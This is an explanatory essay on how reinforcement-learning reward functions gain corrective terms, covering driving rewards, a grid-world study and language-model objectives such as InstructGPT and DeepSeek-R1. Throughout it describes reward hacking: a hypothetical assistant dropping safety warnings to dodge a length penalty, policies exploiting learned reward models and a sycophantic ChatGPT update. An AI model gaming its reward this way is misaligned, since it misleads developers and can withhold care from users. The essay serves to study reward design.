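# How reward functions accumulate corrective terms, and what this costs in specification

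## Reward terms, weights and learned reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by using a rule to score its actions numerically, then adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used it to teach robots to walk and software to drive, and it is now a main stage in training language models. Designers can convey what they want to the system only through the score. When the system does something they did not want, they often add to the scoring rule, and after enough additions a short rule becomes long.

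Suppose a company trains a chat assistant to answer factual questions, and a checking program awards one point if the right fact appears anywhere in the answer. The assistant learns to write long answers, because an answer that mentions six possibilities is more likely to include the right one than an answer that gives only one. Users complain, so the company subtracts a small amount from the score for every word. Answers get shorter, and much of what disappears is padding. But when someone asks whether two painkillers are safe together, the assistant now only says yes, where it used to add that people with liver disease should ask a doctor first. It drops the warning because the added words lower the score and the checking program awards nothing for them.

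The assistant's policy is the rule by which it chooses its words, in practice a neural network. The reward function is the formula that turns an answer into the number training pushes up. It began with one reward term, the point for correctness. The company then added a second term as a patch, which is a change to the training objective meant to stop a particular observed failure. The amount per word is the second term's weight. The company wanted useful answers, but its checker measured only whether a piece of text contained a fact. That measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the designer wants, or while making it worse. The terminology is loose. The essay *Reward Function Design* treats "specification gaming", "Goodhart's law" and "outer misalignment" as near-synonyms of reward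 hacking, and adds that the meaning of "reward hacking" has recently drifted.

The first half of the story has close counterparts in practice. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions a person shows, trained under a score that ignored synonyms. Extra words were not penalized, and each one improved the odds of a match. The lists of emotions grew long, so the developers introduced length penalties in three versions, from strict to loose. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compares training with and without such a penalty. Without it, the model's answers lengthened rapidly while the reasoning before them hardly changed. The penalty kept the answers shorter, and they grew together with the reasoning.

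### The weighted sum

Designers usually combine terms by weighting them and adding them up:

R = r₀ + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

R is the total reward for one output (in robotics, often for one moment of movement). The original task reward is r₀, here the point for a correct answer. The n added terms are r₁ to rₙ, and each is multiplied by a weight w, which sets how much one unit of that term counts relative to the rest of the sum. In the example, r₁ is the number of words and w₁ might be −0.001, so a 300-word answer loses 0.3 points. Designers mostly find the weights by trial and error, and the scale used to measure each term matters as much as its weight.

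Some published objectives have only a few terms. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses only an accuracy reward and a length reward. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, includes a bonus of 0.1 for answers that keep to one language throughout, because early runs had produced text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an account of a ChatGPT update that flattered users, describes the same arrangement at commercial scale, with reward signals from a variety of sources whose selection and relative weighting shape the trained model's behaviour.

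*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes length only in correct answers. A correct answer earns 1 minus γ times its length, where γ is a small factor that keeps length from dominating, and a wrong answer earns 0. *AffectGPT-RL* multiplies the accuracy score by the length penalty. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) discusses keeping the components separate as a list of numbers, called a vector reward. This preserves more information, but someone still has to decide how much of one component to give up for another.

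### From score to training update

A reward of 0.7 means little without other rewards to compare it with. In a widely used family of methods named after Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward function scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and advantages further from zero have a stronger effect. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that some later versions drop.

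Take four answers to the painkiller question, with the simple subtraction and no division:

| Answer | Advantage with no length penalty | With 0.001 off per word | With 0.003 off per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no warning, 100 words | +0.25 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Correct, with warning, 300 words | +0.25 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Correct, rambling, 500 words | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 100 words | −0.75 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

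Without a penalty, the three correct answers get the same push. With a penalty of 0.001 per word, the answer with the warning gets half the push of the answer without it. At 0.003, the rambling correct answer does worse than the wrong one, even though correctness is still worth the same.

Only differences within the group count, so adding the same constant to all four rewards would not change any figure in the table. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses this property to design a length penalty for reasoning models, and also describes what can happen when the coefficient is too large. If the designers subtract the penalty from a reward of 1, a long correct answer can receive almost no reward. The model then produces fewer such answers, and accuracy collapses once answers are too short for the model to work the problem out.

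### Learned reward models

A program can check a sum or a date. It is much harder to write a formula for a tactful reply or a good summary, and for these, developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, on human or AI judgements. A judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. The network learns to give each output a score from which the judge's choice can be predicted, under a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

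P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. For each pair, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the judge's choice, which pushes the score of the chosen output up relative to the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding five points to every score would change no prediction, so the book warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

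A comparison records which answer the judge preferred but not why. The judge may have liked its accuracy, tone or length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people make these judgements under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further limits of the Bradley–Terry approach: it forces a preference between equally good answers, it reduces every kind of quality to one number, and the resulting models tend to score longer answers higher. The same number also has to combine the views of judges who disagree. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference, because the single score depends on an unstated rule for combining their views.

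A designer can remove the length term from a hand-written reward by setting its weight to zero. A learned reward model may favour length just as strongly, but it has no such weight to change. Researchers at OpenAI acknowledge on the company's alignment blog that reward models can learn behaviours the researchers do not fully understand, including flattery and superficial style. They contrast reward models with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that another language model uses to score an answer. People can read and edit a rubric, but its developers calibrate it against far fewer human preferences than a reward model.

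A learned score can also be one term among several in the weighted sum, which brings back the problem of choosing weights. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic used a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, this signal overpowered the primary rewards.

Pushed hard enough, a policy will find outputs that a reward model overrates. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare fragments of text because some quirk of the reward model's training gives them a high score. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage of training:

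R = r − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, r is the reward model's score, π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and large when the policy favours text to which the starting model gives very low probability. To estimate it, the training program samples an answer from the policy, computes the logarithm of the probability each model gives that answer, and takes the difference. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how much it can change to increase the reward.

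Unlike the assistant's length penalty, which targets a particular fault, the KL penalty restrains every kind of change, wanted or unwanted. It can also be applied outside the reward, as in GRPO, which normally adds it directly to the training loss. Lambert reports that the developers of several reasoning models, including Magistral, left it out as training runs grew longer and rewards that a program can check proved harder to exploit.

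### Where a patch can go

The company with the curt assistant could restore the missing warnings in several ways. It could add a third term, perhaps 0.2 points for including a warning where one is needed, as Mistral did with its language bonus. It could lower the weight on length and accept some rambling. If a reward model supplies part of the score, the company could collect new comparisons in which raters prefer the answer with the warning, and retrain the model on them. The weighted sum would then look the same as before, and the correction would be visible only in the reward model's training data.

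Developers can also correct a model's behavior without changing the reward. They can filter or rewrite the examples the model trains on. Lambert describes changes to the training data as the accepted remedy for over-refusal, the habit some 2023 chatbots had of declining harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a stuck process on a Linux computer. Another option is to add an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text placed ahead of a conversation, which Lambert says developers use partly "to patch behaviors".

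Correcting a single fault may require changes in more than one place. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* describes models that mentioned goblins and similar creatures far too often. The company removed a reward signal that favoured them and filtered training data containing creature-words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool, and published a command for users who wanted the creatures back. Only the first of these changes altered the reward, and it removed a term. Counting the terms in a reward function can therefore miss much of the correction made elsewhere.

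"Specification cost" is used here as a working term for the human and computing effort needed to make an objective express what its designers want, including choosing terms, setting weights, collecting judgements and checking the result. The term is not settled, and the literature mostly describes these parts separately. Ibrahim and colleagues include among the general pitfalls of reward design the difficulty of designing and interpreting a function with many factors, and of judging objectively whether a reward function works. Lambert calls training on human feedback far more costly in compute, data and time than simple fine-tuning on example answers.

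Even a single term can need a fair amount of specification. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a length penalty used to restrain policies that had become too verbose. The penalty applies only to successful attempts. It starts when a turn passes 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), approaches 0.1 points near 5,000, and grows harsher beyond that, up to 0.2. The average over the turns cannot exceed 0.3. To discourage long answers, somebody had to choose the starting point, the allowance, the weight and the cap.

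Each added term brings another weight, and every weight affects the same total reward. This raises three questions: why designers keep adding terms, how the terms affect one another, and whether anyone removes a term after the fault it was meant to correct is gone.

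## How hand-written reward functions gain terms

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. One reward term was enough for balancing alone. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish account of that stage, Randløv (1998) reports that the program received only a penalty when the bicycle fell over. It fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

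The penalty for falling did not reward progress toward the goal, which was a kilometre away, so Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded the program for moving toward it. At first they set no penalty for moving away, and the bicycle rode in circles near its starting point. Suppose each metre of approach earns one point and the circle is 40 metres across. Each lap takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and 40 metres back, for a gain of 40 points. After 25 laps it has earned as much as it would by riding the kilometre to the goal, and it can keep circling. Randløv and Alstrøm then penalised heading away from the goal, and if that penalty is one point per metre, a lap earns nothing.

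This reward included a penalty for falling from the start. The researchers added the reward for approach because the task had grown, and they could plan it before training anything. They added the penalty for retreat as a patch, after seeing the circling. The finished formula may combine approach and retreat in a single progress term, so someone who reads only the formula would not know that the term took two attempts to write.

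### The design loop

Designers still work much as Randløv and Alstrøm did. They write a reward, train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. If something looks wrong, they decide what the fault is, add a term or change a weight, and train again.

NVIDIA's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the company's robot simulator, works through one round of revision with small wheeled robots that should drive in a commanded direction. The revised reward multiplies the robot's forward speed by a measure of how well it is facing the right way, so the robot gets no reward for speed without some alignment. Training went faster, but when the command pointed behind them, the robots learned to drive in reverse. Speed and alignment are both negative when a robot reverses toward a target behind it, so their product is positive and the robot gets as much reward as if it had turned round and driven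 forward. The tutorial notes that this may be acceptable. The designer has to decide whether reversing is a fault, and needs to revise the reward again only if it is.

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 92 per cent had used trial and error on the latest one. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the trained policy, and only two by scoring example runs. Asked what they did when the policy fell short, with several answers allowed, thirteen said they had changed the reward because the policy had stopped improving before it was good enough, and seven said they had changed it to close a loophole the policy was using. In this small group, more designers revised rewards to help a policy learn than to stop it exploiting a flaw.

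### Eight checks on driving rewards

Driving is a useful case because it has many requirements: the car should arrive, hit nothing, obey the law and not frighten its passengers. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined 19 publications that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail and mostly with help from their authors. They were confident that 13 used reward shaping, and considered 2 more arguable. Shaping here means rewarding behaviour that the designer expects to help, in addition to rewarding the results of the drive. Examples include rewarding the car for keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. This behaviour is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably.

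Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first five identifies a problem with the reward:

- It contains shaping without a safe method, such as potential-based shaping, or a good argument that the shaping does no harm.
- It ranks two drives in an order that people would reject.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
- It encourages a loophole that a trained policy has found.
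- It leaves out an outcome that matters.

The other three are warning signs: the reward counts the same outcome twice, its designers tuned it by trial and error, and the publication describes the training problem incompletely.

A reward function gives a car no incentive to avoid harms it does not measure, so a car rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort may learn to accelerate and brake hard. To check for missing attributes, Knox and colleagues listed outcomes that matter in driving, including fuel use, wear on the vehicle and passenger experience, and judged that all ten reward functions lacked at least one. They call the exercise highly subjective because there is no agreed full list. They propose adding the missing attribute, which makes the reward function longer.

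Redundant attributes are terms that partly measure the same thing. For example, if one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice. Deleting either term would lose something, because the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers everyday wear. One suggested fix is to split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to outside objects, and repairs, then drop the repairs part because the original repair term already covers it. This removes the overlap but increases the number of terms from two to three.

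One of the surveyed rewards subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle and another 100 for being in the oncoming lane. The collision penalty applies once, because a collision ends the drive, while the lane penalty applies every tenth of a second. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a car that crashes after one second in the oncoming lane loses 1,000 points for being in the lane and 100 for the crash.

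### One driving reward, term by term

CARLA is a widely used driving simulator, and the paper that introduced it trained a policy with this reward, as Knox and colleagues set it out:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Each Δ is a change since the previous moment. Δd is the distance gained along the shortest route, in metres, and encourages the car to start moving. Δv is the change in speed, in kilometres per hour, and discourages crawling. Δc is the change in collision damage, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs is the change in the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk, and Δo is the change in the share that overlaps the other lane.

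Every term rewards or penalizes a change, so gains and losses cancel over a drive if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. A car that moves fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points and regains them when it leaves, no matter how far it drove there. The speed term likewise depends only on the car's speed at the start and end of the drive.

Knox and colleagues compare three drives on a one-kilometre route. A car that stays parked scores 0. A car that completes the route scores 1,003, with 1,000 points for distance and 3 for ending at 60 kilometres an hour. A car that drives well for 500 metres and then crashes in the other lane scores 501. It gains 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Under this reward, a car that is certain to crash after 500 metres still scores higher by setting off than by staying parked.

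The reward contains a collision term, so checking only for missing attributes would not reveal the fault. To make the parked car score higher than the car that crashes halfway, the designers would have to multiply the collision weight by about 25 million. On a route ten times as long, that weight would still be too small, because the moving car would collect about 5,000 points before crashing.

Of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way, seven scored the crash higher than the parked car. The other two ranked the drives correctly but still allowed far too many collisions. Even under the strictest reward, a policy would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

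A heavy collision penalty can stop a policy from learning to drive at all, because a beginner crashes so often that its best option is to stay parked. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting from a better policy or adding shaping that is kept separate from the true reward. The weighting problem they describe is harder to avoid, because the collision weight that works in training depends on how well the policy drives at that stage. A weight chosen for a beginner will usually be too low for the skilled driver it becomes.

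### How many terms, and which were patches

The survey's appendix sets out the ten rewards in a common format, so their terms can be counted. Nine of the rewards are sums or can be read as sums, and each separately scored outcome counts as one term in the table.

| Driving task | Terms | What the terms discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | 3 | Delay; changes of speed; collisions, with a larger penalty at higher speed |
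| Choosing speed and lane | 3 | Straying from the desired speed; changing lanes; the third term is a constant |
| Crossing an intersection with a blocked view | 3 | Delay; collisions; failing to get across |
| Driving among slower cars | 4 | Low speed; staying behind others; changing lanes; collisions |
| Following a computed path through a town | 4 | Wrong speed; distance from the path; wrong heading; anything that ends the drive |
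| Driving through a roundabout | 5 | Going too slowly or too fast; sharp steering; collisions; leaving the lane; delay |
| Town driving, CARLA's own reward | 5 | Lack of progress; losing speed; damage; the sidewalk; the other lane |
| Town driving, starting from human examples | 5 | Steering against the command; wrong speed; collisions; the sidewalk; the oncoming lane |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 7 | Not arriving; crashing or running out of time; red lights; the wrong lane; straying from the chosen speed; covering little ground; closeness to other vehicles |

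The constant in the second row adds one point at every step. Because that task has no end, the policy receives the point whatever it does, so the term cannot make one action better than another. The nine rewards serve different tasks, and their term counts show no trend over time.

A long reward function may have only a few terms. Brodeur, who worked on self-driving vehicles in video games as an intern at Ubisoft, mentions seeing a reward function there that took almost 400 lines of code, but much of that could be conditions and measurements inside a few terms. Some designers deliberately keep the reward short. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, documentation for a set of driving simulations, explains that its developers did not want to specify every aspect of good driving. They left out a term for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, expecting the policy to learn this because that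 car might brake at any time.

A table of reward terms does not show when each term was added. A designer could plan terms for progress and collisions in advance, because both follow from the purpose of driving. A penalty for sharp steering could be an early guess about smooth driving or a response to a policy that swerved. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, and they suspect that designers had already found such loopholes and removed them through tuning. If so, some of the terms in the table are patches for failures that were never published.

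Whether a term is planned or a patch also depends on the project. In the practitioner survey, 15 of the 24 had based their first draft at least partly on a reward function someone else had written. A term that one team adds after a failure can therefore be part of another team's starting design, and the second team may never have seen the fault the term was meant to correct.

The tenth reward in the survey, from a racing game, is unusual because its authors published several versions. The simplest pays for speed along the track. Another multiplies speed by a factor that falls when the car points away from the track's direction or moves away from its centre:

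r = v(cos α − d)

Here v is speed, α is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre. A fast racing line cuts across corners, which this reward penalises. The authors acknowledged that their cars did not take the best line, partly because the cars always tried to stay in the middle. Two further versions use the same three quantities but penalise distance differently. One applies no penalty until the car is more than half the road's width from the centre, and the other increases the penalty gradually around that point. With each version, the designer must also choose where the penalty starts or how steeply it rises.

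### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

All eight author teams who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or terms until the policy drove well enough. Knox and colleagues treat this as a warning sign because a reward function is supposed to define the problem, and these designers were changing the problem until their algorithm could solve it. The resulting reward function may suit one algorithm and length of training but work badly with others. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate, and for changes the designer makes after learning more about what the task requires by watching a policy. The change to the bicycle's reward could be defended as a change to a shaping reward, since the reward for approaching the goal was only there to help the program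 find it.

Booth and colleagues tested how closely a reward can become tied to one training setup, using Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Each meal relieves hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

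A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers allowed each number nine possible values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that plainly rewarded the wrong behaviour, leaving 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each using Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and then repeated the training with different settings.

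One setting was the discount factor, which controls how much a future reward counts now. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 11 per cent at 0.8. One of the reward functions gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger during training when the discount factor was 0.8, compared with about 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99.

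The researchers also ranked all 5,196 rewards under each setting and compared the rankings with a measure that gives 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The values were between 0.04 and 0.12. For 107 rewards written by people and trained with different algorithms, they were between −0.08 and 0.25. With ten runs per reward, the rankings contain some chance variation, which by itself lowers these figures. But the largest differences between settings remained when the researchers repeated those comparisons 1,000 times.

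Booth and colleagues use the term "reward overfitting" for cases where a reward does best with the algorithm and settings on which its designer tuned it, but another reward would do better across a wider range. A weight that corrected a fault under one algorithm may therefore do little, or do harm, under another.

### How experts revise a reward

The same researchers then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to solve Hungry Thirsty. The participants chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained agents, and talked aloud as they worked. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain reward, which pays one point for each step without hunger, but 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward. On average they tried 4.1 versions.

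Fifty-three per cent of participants submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that the best policy under it would feed the agent less well than possible in at least one layout. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were close together, but only 47 per cent worked when they were in opposite corners. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained four or five saw only a few of the twelve possible layouts. They could not tell from a policy's success in those layouts whether the reward failed in the others.

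The researchers could assess overfitting for 22 participants, who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout. Fifteen, or 68 per cent, had overfitted. One had tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm, then submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. The test was demanding because it counted a participant as overfitting if any earlier reward did much better with any of three standard algorithms. Participants had no reason to prepare for all three, because the organizers had promised to train each submission with the participant's own choice of algorithm. A measure based on the average over the three algorithms put the share at 46 per cent.

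The most common mistake was to rank the four states from best to worst and turn the ranking into numbers. Eighty-three per cent of participants reasoned this way at some point. One thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for the reverse, 1 for neither and −1 for both. The best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 points a step. Leaving to find food is risky because, if the food is nine steps away, there is about a 61 per cent chance that thirst returns on the way, and then the agent loses a point at every step until it gets back to the water. The participant had ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty highest, but training adds up rewards over a whole episode, and staying at the water gives a higher total.

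Half the participants named a specific error at least once before changing their reward. One realized that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large, because the agent would keep incurring it until it got back to the water. Others picked numbers that seemed about right and waited to see what happened. Participants could change the values of four numbers but could not add a term, so the study shows only how people reweight a reward.

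About 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might spend a long time in one state. One of them explained that it was a mistake to reward the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect points at the water and never look for food. Yet this participant's final reward function gave 0.5 for that state.

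## How language-model training objectives gain terms

A driving reward is a formula whose terms its designers can all read, but developers of chat assistants started with a learned reward model. Some of the first terms they added were meant to limit the side effects of training on it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers, then trained the policy on its score with a KL penalty. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, but InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several older tests, including reading comprehension and translation.

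The researchers answered with a third term, which rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 first learned from:

objective = r − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · log π(x)

Here x is a passage of that text, log π(x) rises with the probability the policy gives the passage, and γ is the weight. Training averages each part over many answers and passages. The term recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising β, which needs no new term, but this worked less well. The new term required a second stream of training text and another weight to set.

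Helpfulness and safety can conflict. When someone asks how to make a weapon, for example, the most helpful answer may be the least safe. For Meta's chat models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, therefore trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and wrote a rule for choosing between their scores. The rule uses the safety score if the prompt comes from a set written to provoke unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise it uses the helpfulness score. On an ordinary prompt, raising an answer's safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 therefore switches its reward from the safety score to the helpfulness score. The developers did not have to weigh safety against helpfulness, but they had to choose a threshold and label the prompts.

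Length was harder to correct. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that a reward for length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from training on a reward model. One remedy is to subtract a length term from the score. Another is to change the reward model's training data, which adds no term to the objective. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for a reasoning model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), keeping the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the whole dataset so that the reward model would be less likely to learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

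Human raters did not always reward the kind of refusal that developers wanted. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) mentions raters at OpenAI who favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Correcting the preference data would have meant relabelling it, so the researchers instead wrote short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a brief apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates whether each statement holds, and the researchers add a small weighted sum of the results to the reward model's score. If the company changes what it wants from a refusal, it can edit the statements and refit the weights.

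### DeepSeek-R1: from two terms to five

DeepSeek published the training objectives of two related models in unusual detail. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason with only two equally weighted reward terms. An accuracy reward used a rule to compare boxed answers to maths problems with known solutions, and a compiler to run programs against test cases. A format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, so that people could tell it apart from the answer. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs, and because retraining reward models takes computing power and complicates the process.

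On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Neither reward term penalized this, because reasoning that switches languages can still end in the right number and have its tags in the right place.

For the full DeepSeek-R1, the developers first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

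r_language = words of reasoning in the target language / all words of reasoning

This fraction is added directly to the total reward. Suppose the accuracy and format rewards are worth one point each (the report gives them equal weights but no point values). A correct, well-formatted answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language then scores 2.5, still more than the 2 points for a wrong answer that is well-formatted and entirely in the right language. Magistral's bonus for avoiding the same fault gives no partial credit.

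A small reward term can still have a large effect on training. DeepSeek samples 16 answers to each question, and its version of GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers are correct and well formatted, but eight are wholly in the target language and eight are 98 per cent in it, the average language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The first eight answers then get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The advantages would be the same if language were equal and half the answers were wrong. On questions that the model has mastered, a two-percentage-point difference in language can therefore affect training as much as the difference between right and wrong does on other questions.

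DeepSeek tested the language reward by training a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward and steadily declined without it. The reward left mathematics performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse, a loss DeepSeek accepted because people find the output easier to read. The experiment is good evidence that the reward keeps language mixing from increasing during training, but it used a small model that already imitated DeepSeek-R1, so the size of the coding loss in the full model is uncertain.

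A second stage of reinforcement learning extended the training beyond problems with checkable answers. The report gives the reward for this stage as a sum:

R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language

The reasoning part of the reward is still accuracy plus format. The general part is a format reward plus a score from either a helpfulness or a safety reward model, depending on which dataset the prompt comes from. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, which another DeepSeek model had judged four times each with the positions shuffled. The developers kept a pair only if the average scores differed by more than one point. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

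The developers also had to decide which part of the output each model would score. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, which reduces its influence on how the policy reasons. The safety model also scores the reasoning, since harmful material can appear there.

This brought back the weakness that DeepSeek had avoided in R1-Zero. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek therefore included general prompts and preference rewards in only the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 training steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives a different reason for the late introduction, which is that it became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. The two explanations are compatible, but DeepSeek's implies that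 more steps with preference rewards would have harmed even a model that reasoned well.

R1-Zero's two terms had grown to five kinds of reward: accuracy, format, language, helpfulness and safety. The language reward was added to correct a visible fault. The helpfulness and safety rewards, like the bicycle's reward for approaching its goal, were added because the task had widened, and they needed their own correction, the 400-step limit.

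### Length penalties and mixed judges in later reports

Other groups soon tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, and many added a term for length. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys these attempts and finds little agreement on what the term should do. One version rewards answers close to a requested length. Another rewards short answers provided accuracy is maintained. A third penalises only answers over a maximum length, and the penalty grows with each extra token. A fourth uses a cosine curve to encourage short reasoning when the answer is correct and longer reasoning when it is wrong, on the idea that a failed attempt might have needed more work. Some groups rewarded accuracy alone.

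*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also includes a length penalty among its three rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. The other two are the outcome reward and the language-consistency reward, which was still in use almost a year after R1. DeepSeek used the length penalty to reduce the cost and delay of running the model, and accepted lower scores in exchange.

The company also released an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which it trained with a weaker length penalty. The variant does better and writes more on every benchmark the report uses to compare the two:

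| Test | V3.2: score (thousand tokens) | Speciale: score (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 93.1 (16) | 96.0 (23) |
| HMMT February 2025, mathematics | 92.5 (19) | 99.2 (27) |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 83.3 (16) | 88.7 (27) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 25.1 (21) | 30.6 (35) |

The gap in the table reflects several changes, and the share due to the length penalty is unknown. DeepSeek attributes part of the gap to the limit on length, but it also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and used additional data and a different reward method for mathematical proofs. The report is also inconsistent about the penalty, describing it as reduced in one place and removed in another.

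The language reward is also hard to judge on its own in V3.2, because DeepSeek found another way to keep the language consistent. Many systems exclude very unlikely words when they generate text. DeepSeek began applying the same restriction during the training update, so that the policy would choose from the same set of words in training as in generation, and found that this preserved language consistency. It kept the language reward as well, and the report's description of the reward does not include a test of whether the model still needs both.

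*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) splits the length penalty further. The model has three modes, from quick replies to very long reasoning, and DeepSeek trained specialists for them with different length penalties and context limits. This avoids having to find one penalty that suits both easy and hard questions, but it gives the developers more values to set. For the longest mode, they also added a system prompt instruction to be thorough, so the reward only partly controls length.

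For tasks without checkable answers, DeepSeek moved away from the kind of reward model it had used in R1. It had already used V3's own votes on open-ended answers as feedback in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that combining six such votes raised the model's score on a test of judging ability from 87.0 to 89.6. In V4, the policy judges answers against written rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it with reinforcement learning on both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations and gives robust scores, but it does not compare the method with the old reward models alongside that claim. Such a comparison would be useful because a policy that grades its own work could miss its own mistakes.

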